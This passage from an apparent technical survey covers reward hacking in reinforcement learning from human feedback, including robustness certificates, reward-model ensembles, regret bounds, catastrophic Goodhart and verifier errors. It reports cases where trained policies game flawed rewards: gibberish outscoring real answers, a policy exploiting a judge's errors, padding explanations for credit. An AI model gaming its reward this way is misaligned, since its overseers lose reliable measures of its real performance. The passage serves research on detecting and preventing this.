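Much of SignCert-PO's large gain on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. The baseline is also sensitive to the set-up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% for GRPO on the same task, with a policy of the same family and size and the same gold model. SignCert-PO also still needs a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Ono and colleagues set that penalty's weight to 0.001,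 the gold reward collapsed with both methods.

The gold model for the smaller policies was an earlier Skywork reward model, and the gibberish results give reason to doubt any reward model used as a judge. Ono and colleagues therefore had an unrelated model, Gemma 3 27B, judge the Pythia 1B summaries. The ranking stayed the same, with SignCert-PO at 43.7%, AdvPO at 25.1% and Dr.GRPO at 13.3%.

Another result raises doubts about why the method works. Weighting responses only by the size of the advantage, without using their distance from the mean, gave 54.3% on Pythia 1B. This achieved about 85% of the full method's improvement over Dr.GRPO, so most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to responses with near-average scores.

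The other result is that higher reward model accuracy did not always come with a higher win rate, although Ono and colleagues credit their method's success to keeping accuracy high. Accuracy here is how often the reward model agrees with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses. With a reward model that had overfitted after training on 20 rounds of preference data, a quantile of 0.4 raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 69.2%, but the win rate was 43.0%, against 64.1% for Dr.GRPO. The best quantile reached a win rate of 56.1%.

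### What the certificate leaves out

The radius is exact when only the head can change. For changes to all the weights θ, Ono and colleagues give a first-order approximation, |A_j| divided by the length of A_j's gradient with respect to θ. This approximation can fail badly. If A(θ) = 1 − θ² and the trained value is θ = 0, the gradient is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, although the sign flips just beyond θ = 1. The head radius is never smaller than this approximation, so the head radius can overstate how much change the whole model tolerates.

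The head radius works better as a way to rank responses. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to every weight of a Pythia 1B reward model, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same. But they drew only ten noise samples, and results under random noise are weak evidence about the worst direction.

The radius also depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight in the head by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but in the example it changes the radii to 0.08, 0.20 and 0.12. Response 2's sign goes from the least reliable to the most reliable. Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that largely avoids this problem by measuring changes to the head according to how tightly the preference data constrain each direction. This version requires the reward model's training data, which developers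 often lack for downloaded models.

A more basic problem is that the feature extractor can be wrong even when the radius is large. If we add a gibberish response with features (20, 4) to the example, it scores 20.8 and has a radius of 1.02, the length of w and the largest radius any response can have. It raises the group average so much that the three original responses all get negative advantages, with radii between 0.92 and 1.02. At ε = 0.3, all four responses keep about 70% of their advantages, and training strongly reinforces the gibberish. If the extractor gives gibberish the same features as an excellent answer, every head gives both the same score, so no ball of heads contains a correct one.

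Random errors would do much less harm. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that each score carries an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s, and derives

probability of the right sign = Φ( |true advantage| / (s·√(1 − 1/K)) ),

where Φ is the Gaussian function from the smoothing bounds. With eight responses and s equal to the true advantage, the sign is right 86% of the time. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that GRPO still improves on the reference policy when rewards flip at random, though it converges to a lower accuracy. Reward hacking is different because optimisation favours responses whose errors are large and positive.

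### Ensembles of reward models

Using a ball around the trained parameters assumes that every direction of change is equally plausible. An ensemble is instead a sample of reward models that training could have produced, usually obtained by repeating training with different random seeds. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose an ensemble has three heads, (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (1, 0.3). In the example, all three heads give response 1 a score of 2 and response 3 a score of 0, but they give response 2 scores of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.9 respectively.

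| Rule | Combined score of response 2 | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

effective reward = −β·ln( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where β is the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of the expansion gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For response 2 and β = 1, the full formula gives 1.08, close to the 1.09 in the table.

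Taking the minimum score across an ensemble requires its members to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one member scores every response to a prompt 100 points lower than the others do, the minimum always comes from that member. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

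Coste and colleagues used five reward models and a gold model, with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither the minimum of the five rewards nor the variance rule showed any sign of overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, both rules also needed a Kullback–Leibler penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with a clearly worse policy.

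Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and were less optimistic. Ensembles beat single models, and did best when members differed in their pretraining seeds as well as their final training. But all members shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with about half of the answers after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members tend to disagree near the decision boundary but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

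Ensemble members that share a feature extractor are especially likely to share errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by attaching several linear heads to one extractor. However, in the example, all three heads would give the gibberish a score between 19.2 and 21.2. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of heads resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles that also varied the extractor by training small additions to its weights.

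A single reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains such a model with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set error ranges that contain the correct value at a chosen rate. This guarantee normally assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out data, but a policy's outputs move away from that data during training.

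### Regularising the policy instead

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and vary the policy's parameters φ. They suspect that hacked rewards are often sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response loses most of the score. With J(φ) as the policy's average reward, they maximise

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²,

which favours broad, flat peaks. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the gradient at φ and again a small step uphill, then compare the two.

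Their argument that flat peaks have more accurate rewards has two main steps. A flat peak in parameter space implies that the policy rarely produces *sharp pairs*, meaning two responses within distance δ whose scores differ by more than K. The proof of this assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a Gaussian of fixed shape, and that the learned reward is smooth in the curvature sense. The other step assumes that the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, with L·δ < K. Sharp pairs must then be errors, and

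excess Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(L·δ))²·P(sharp pair).

If K = 2, L·δ = 0.5 and a tenth of the pairs are sharp, the learned reward's loss is at least 0.013 above the true reward's. With no sharp pairs the bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't show that a flat reward is accurate. Text is also discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between responses is hard to define.

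The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 59.2% of comparisons with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a Kullback–Leibler penalty and 44.2% with neither. In another test, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. From the same starting point, accuracy rose to 55.5% with the Kullback–Leibler penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

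Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could steer a policy towards a flat but wrong peak in the reward, though they say they know of no reward with such peaks. The smallest process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues attacked may have them, since small changes to its optimised inputs left the score high.

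## What a bound on the reward implies for the optimised policy

An upper bound on a learned reward does not by itself guarantee anything about the true quality of the responses a policy produces. If a reward r scores every response between 0 and 20, so does the reversed reward, 20 − r, whose best response is the one r ranks last. To guarantee quality, a developer needs to bound the reward's error or limit how far the policy moves from responses where that error has been measured.

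### From a bound on the error to a bound on regret

Suppose the learned reward r is within ε of the true reward r* for every response. Let ŷ be the response with the highest learned reward and y* the one with the highest true reward. Then

r*(ŷ) ≥ r(ŷ) − ε ≥ r(y*) − ε ≥ r*(y*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because ŷ maximises r. Choosing ŷ therefore loses at most 2ε of true reward. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, errors of 0.5 in opposite directions give both a score of 0.5, and the optimiser may pick the worse one.

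Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the choice, so we can shift them to make ε as small as possible. This doesn't help much for the Skywork model, which scores the gibberish 26.3 points higher than the GPT-5 answers on average. If the gibberish is really no better, no shift can bring ε below 13.15.

In a sequential task, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. An error of at most ε per step changes the total by at most ε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so the same argument gives a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is 20. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100.

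The proof is short, but a valid ε is hard to certify because we have no formula for r* and know it only through people's judgements of particular responses. To cover other responses, we could use Lipschitz constants L for r and L* for r*. The error at distance d from a judged response is then at most the error at that response plus (L + L*)·d. We can prove a value for L with earlier methods, but no one has proved one for L*, which describes human preferences.

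### Limiting how far the policy can move

An average error is easier to measure. Let δ be the average of |r − r*| over the responses of a base policy π₀, and suppose that a new policy π makes no response more than C times as likely. Then

average error under π = Σ π(y)·|r(y) − r*(y)| ≤ C·Σ π₀(y)·|r(y) − r*(y)| = C·δ.

*Best-of-N* sampling returns the highest-scoring of N draws from π₀. In this case C = N, because y is among the draws with probability at most N·π₀(y). With 64 samples, an average error of 0.01 under π₀ can become at most 0.64 under the resulting policy.

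The average error nearly reaches this limit when errors are rare and large. Suppose one response in 10,000 is gibberish that r overrates by 100 points, enough to outscore any other response, and r scores every other response correctly. Then δ = 0.01. The probability that at least one of 64 draws is gibberish is 0.638%, so the average error rises to 0.638.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a different bound, which replaces the largest likelihood ratio with an average:

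average error under π ≤ √(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀) × (root-mean-square error under π₀).

For best-of-64 with no tied scores, the first factor is √(64²/127) ≈ 5.7. If every response has an error of 0.01, the average error is at most 0.057, compared with 0.64 under the simple bound. In the gibberish example, the root-mean-square error is 1, so this bound is 5.7 and the simple bound is tighter. When Hsu and colleagues increased N to 1,024, the true reward under best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

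The likelihood-ratio bound also limits regret. By the same three steps as before, a policy that maximises r subject to the limit C has an average true reward within 2Cδ of the best policy's under that limit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the ideal policy of this kind, which draws only from the top 1/C of the base policy's responses by score. The regret bound compares only policies under the limit, so it does not measure what could be gained from excellent responses that the base policy almost never writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for any selection method, the best achievable regret depends on how well the base policy covers good responses.

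### Where a bound on the score does help

An upper bound on the score is useful in combination with these results, for example in measuring δ. People estimate δ by judging a sample of the base policy's responses, but the sample may miss a rare response with an error large enough to dominate the average. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1. If the average error over 10,000 judged responses is then 0.01, δ is at most 0.0126 with 95% confidence. For the best of 64, the average error is then at most 0.81.

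The other use concerns policies trained with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty of weight β. The policy that exactly maximises this objective multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If no response scores above U and the base policy's average score is m, no response becomes more than

C = e^((U − m)/β)

times as likely. A score certificate therefore gives a likelihood-ratio bound, although real training only approximates the exact maximum.

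For the Skywork model and a base policy that writes as well as GPT-5, the gibberish makes U − m at least 26.3, so C is at least 260 billion for β = 1 and 14 for β = 10. The larger penalty limits the errors but also prevents most of the improvement, because scoring 2 points higher than another response raises a response's relative probability by only 22%.

### Error-regret mismatch

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution *safe*, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L. They divide errors by the range of the true reward, and regret by the gap between the best and worst policies.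 An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low error but its optimal policy has high regret.

Their first theorem is encouraging. If the data distribution gives every action in every situation some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of total reward / range of one-step reward) × (smallest probability in the data) × L.

Consider a single prompt with a good response, worth 1, and a harmful one, worth 0, that makes up 0.1% of the data. A reward model can score the harmful response as high as the good one only if its average error is at least 0.001, which is the error from overrating the harmful response by 1 point. Any smaller average error guarantees the right choice. With γ = 0 and L = 1, the formula requires an error below 0.0007. Fluri and colleagues prove that their condition is tight up to a factor of √2, which accounts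 for the gap between 0.001 and 0.0007.

The condition is impractical for text because it depends on the smallest probability in the data. At least one of the 10⁵¹⁰ possible 100-token responses counted earlier has a probability of 10⁻⁵¹⁰ or less, so ε would have to be even smaller.

Developers are more likely to choose ε first and then collect data. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only actions whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can then overrate those actions and be right about all the others. At ε = 0.01, the two-response example is unsafe. Adding examples of the harmful response would fix this, but if there are 100 different harmful responses, at least one must make up less than 1% of any data that also contain the good response. In general, 1/ε bad policies with no actions in common make every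 data distribution unsafe.

Fluri and colleagues also give an exact test for unregularised policies, a list of linear inequalities that the data probabilities must satisfy. Computing its coefficients requires the true reward, so the test works only for toy problems.

### Regularised policies

The mismatch between reward error and regret persists even when training penalises departures from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy beats the reference policy, provided that the reference isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error bound ε, some data distributions still permit high regret.

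In another version of the two-response example, the reference policy writes the harmful response one time in a million and the KL penalty has weight 1. If r scores the harmful response 18.4 points above the good one, the optimal policy writes it 99% of the time. The reward model's error on that response is 19.4, but its average error on data from the reference policy is only 0.00002. As the harmful response becomes rarer, the lead it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the contribution of a given error to the average shrinks in proportion to the response's probability.

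Their result for reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form. It applies whenever each prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to generate, a condition they expect to be common for language models.

These theorems cover every reward model with low error, including ones that training is unlikely to produce. Lukas Fluri, the lead author, acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis predicts, and leaves open how many of the errors seen in practice come from this mechanism.

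### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes assumptions about the distribution of the error X in the learned reward U = V + X, where V is the true reward. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

To raise the average reward by at least about 10, a policy can give total probability 10/t to responses that score above t, leaving the base policy's other responses in their original proportions. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for two tails:

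| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence if the old probability was 1/t³ | Divergence if it was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, 1/t³, the required divergence falls to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all of such a policy's responses are ordinary ones from the base policy, so if V is light-tailed, the average of V stays near the base policy's level however high U goes. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

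If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward instead grows without bound as β approaches zero. For example, if V and the error X are independent standard Gaussians, responses with a learned reward of u have an average true reward of u/2, so the average true reward rises half as fast as the learned reward.

Independence is essential, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every value of V. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1 and a large error, so the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. The limit is 1 because responses with V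 near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, and so make up most of the highest-scoring responses. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.) Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed. This example would contradict that as a general rule, so their conclusion must rest on a different formal setting.

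In the catastrophic case, the optimisation is useless but not necessarily harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call useless optimisation the weak form of the law and harmful optimisation the strong form, and prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines which one occurs.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but a bound can introduce its own errors. For instance, if a trading system is rewarded on clipped profits, a gain or loss that passes the limit has the same effect on the reward however large it is.

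Another remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily than KL does and, in the extreme case, equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, C. In one version, a response's probability is multiplied by the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a score of 40 gets three times the weight of a score of 20, compared with 485 million times under a KL penalty with β = 1. They prove that a fixed divergence limit keeps the average learned reward finite for many heavy tails, though their assumption excludes power laws such as 1/t³. The result doesn't show that the true reward improves.

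### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 random token strings, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. Starling's scores did look roughly Gaussian on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to a realistic base policy.

They then searched for high-scoring inputs to Starling. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the base policy was about −1,340. Using it for 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.019. The same divergence would allow a policy to produce only the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses. The divergence penalty protects against such inputs only if β is large enough. If a piece of Skywork gibberish had the same log-probability,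 its 26.3-point advantage would outweigh the penalty for any β below about 0.02.

Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. Kwa and colleagues add that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and that a stronger search might find higher scores. A tail test also shares a weakness with CLEVER, because it extrapolates from sampled values to those the sample missed.

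Newer measurements don't settle the question. Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a range from light to heavy. But by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so for one set of experiments they had to create heavy tails artificially.

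### Tests with a known true reward

If the true reward has a known form, a few questions can sometimes show that a policy is good. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) call a policy ε-value aligned if its expected true reward is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. They assume that the agent maximises its own reward, and that this reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features.

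Suppose three options have features A = (2, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 3), and the human's weights are (1, 0.2), which makes A the best. An agent with weights (w₁, w₂) chooses A exactly when w₁ > w₂ and 2w₁ > 3w₂, so asking it to compare A with B and A with C fully tests whether it chooses the best option. An agent with weights (1, 0.5) passes and has no regret, even though it overrates C by 0.9. An agent with weights (1, 0.8) fails because it prefers C.

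Brown and colleagues prove that questions about the agent's weights, rewards, long-run values or preferences between trajectories allow exact tests of alignment. Questions about actions alone are not enough in general. They also prove that tests in two specially designed environments can establish alignment across an infinite family of environments. The main obstacle to applying these results to reward models is the assumption of shared features. A reward model's last layer may be linear, but nobody can guarantee that human preferences are linear in that layer's input features.

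Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control rules allow or block a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate exactly which features justify each decision and give every explanation a true score. They trained the model on this score and on several degraded versions of it. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. The model's true score started at 0.731.

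| Training reward | Selection error | Final training reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Share of the relevant features cited | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision is correct | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards overrate explanations that cite too many features, and the model learned to pad its answers. The last reward had the highest selection error but did less damage. Nearly every answer soon got full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure from the selection error, whether the reward is too high on average, and a short trial of how quickly the reward reaches its maximum. The reward in the second row did worse than the exact score in all ten replications, by more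 than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the damage varied.

Without an exact score, this kind of failure can't be detected from training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 50% of a policy's responses, and a fifth of those are incorrect. If training raises the acceptance rate to 60%, but two fifths of the accepted responses are now incorrect, the reward rises while the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%.

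An error-free verifier could have produced the same record of prompts, responses and rewards as one that accepts some wrong responses. Moya and colleagues use this to prove that no monitor can detect the wrong acceptances from the record alone, and that no training correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct responses. They propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness and adjusting training accordingly. In a language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and the audits reversed this trend. The guarantee for this method is local to the current policy, and it holds only if the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward.
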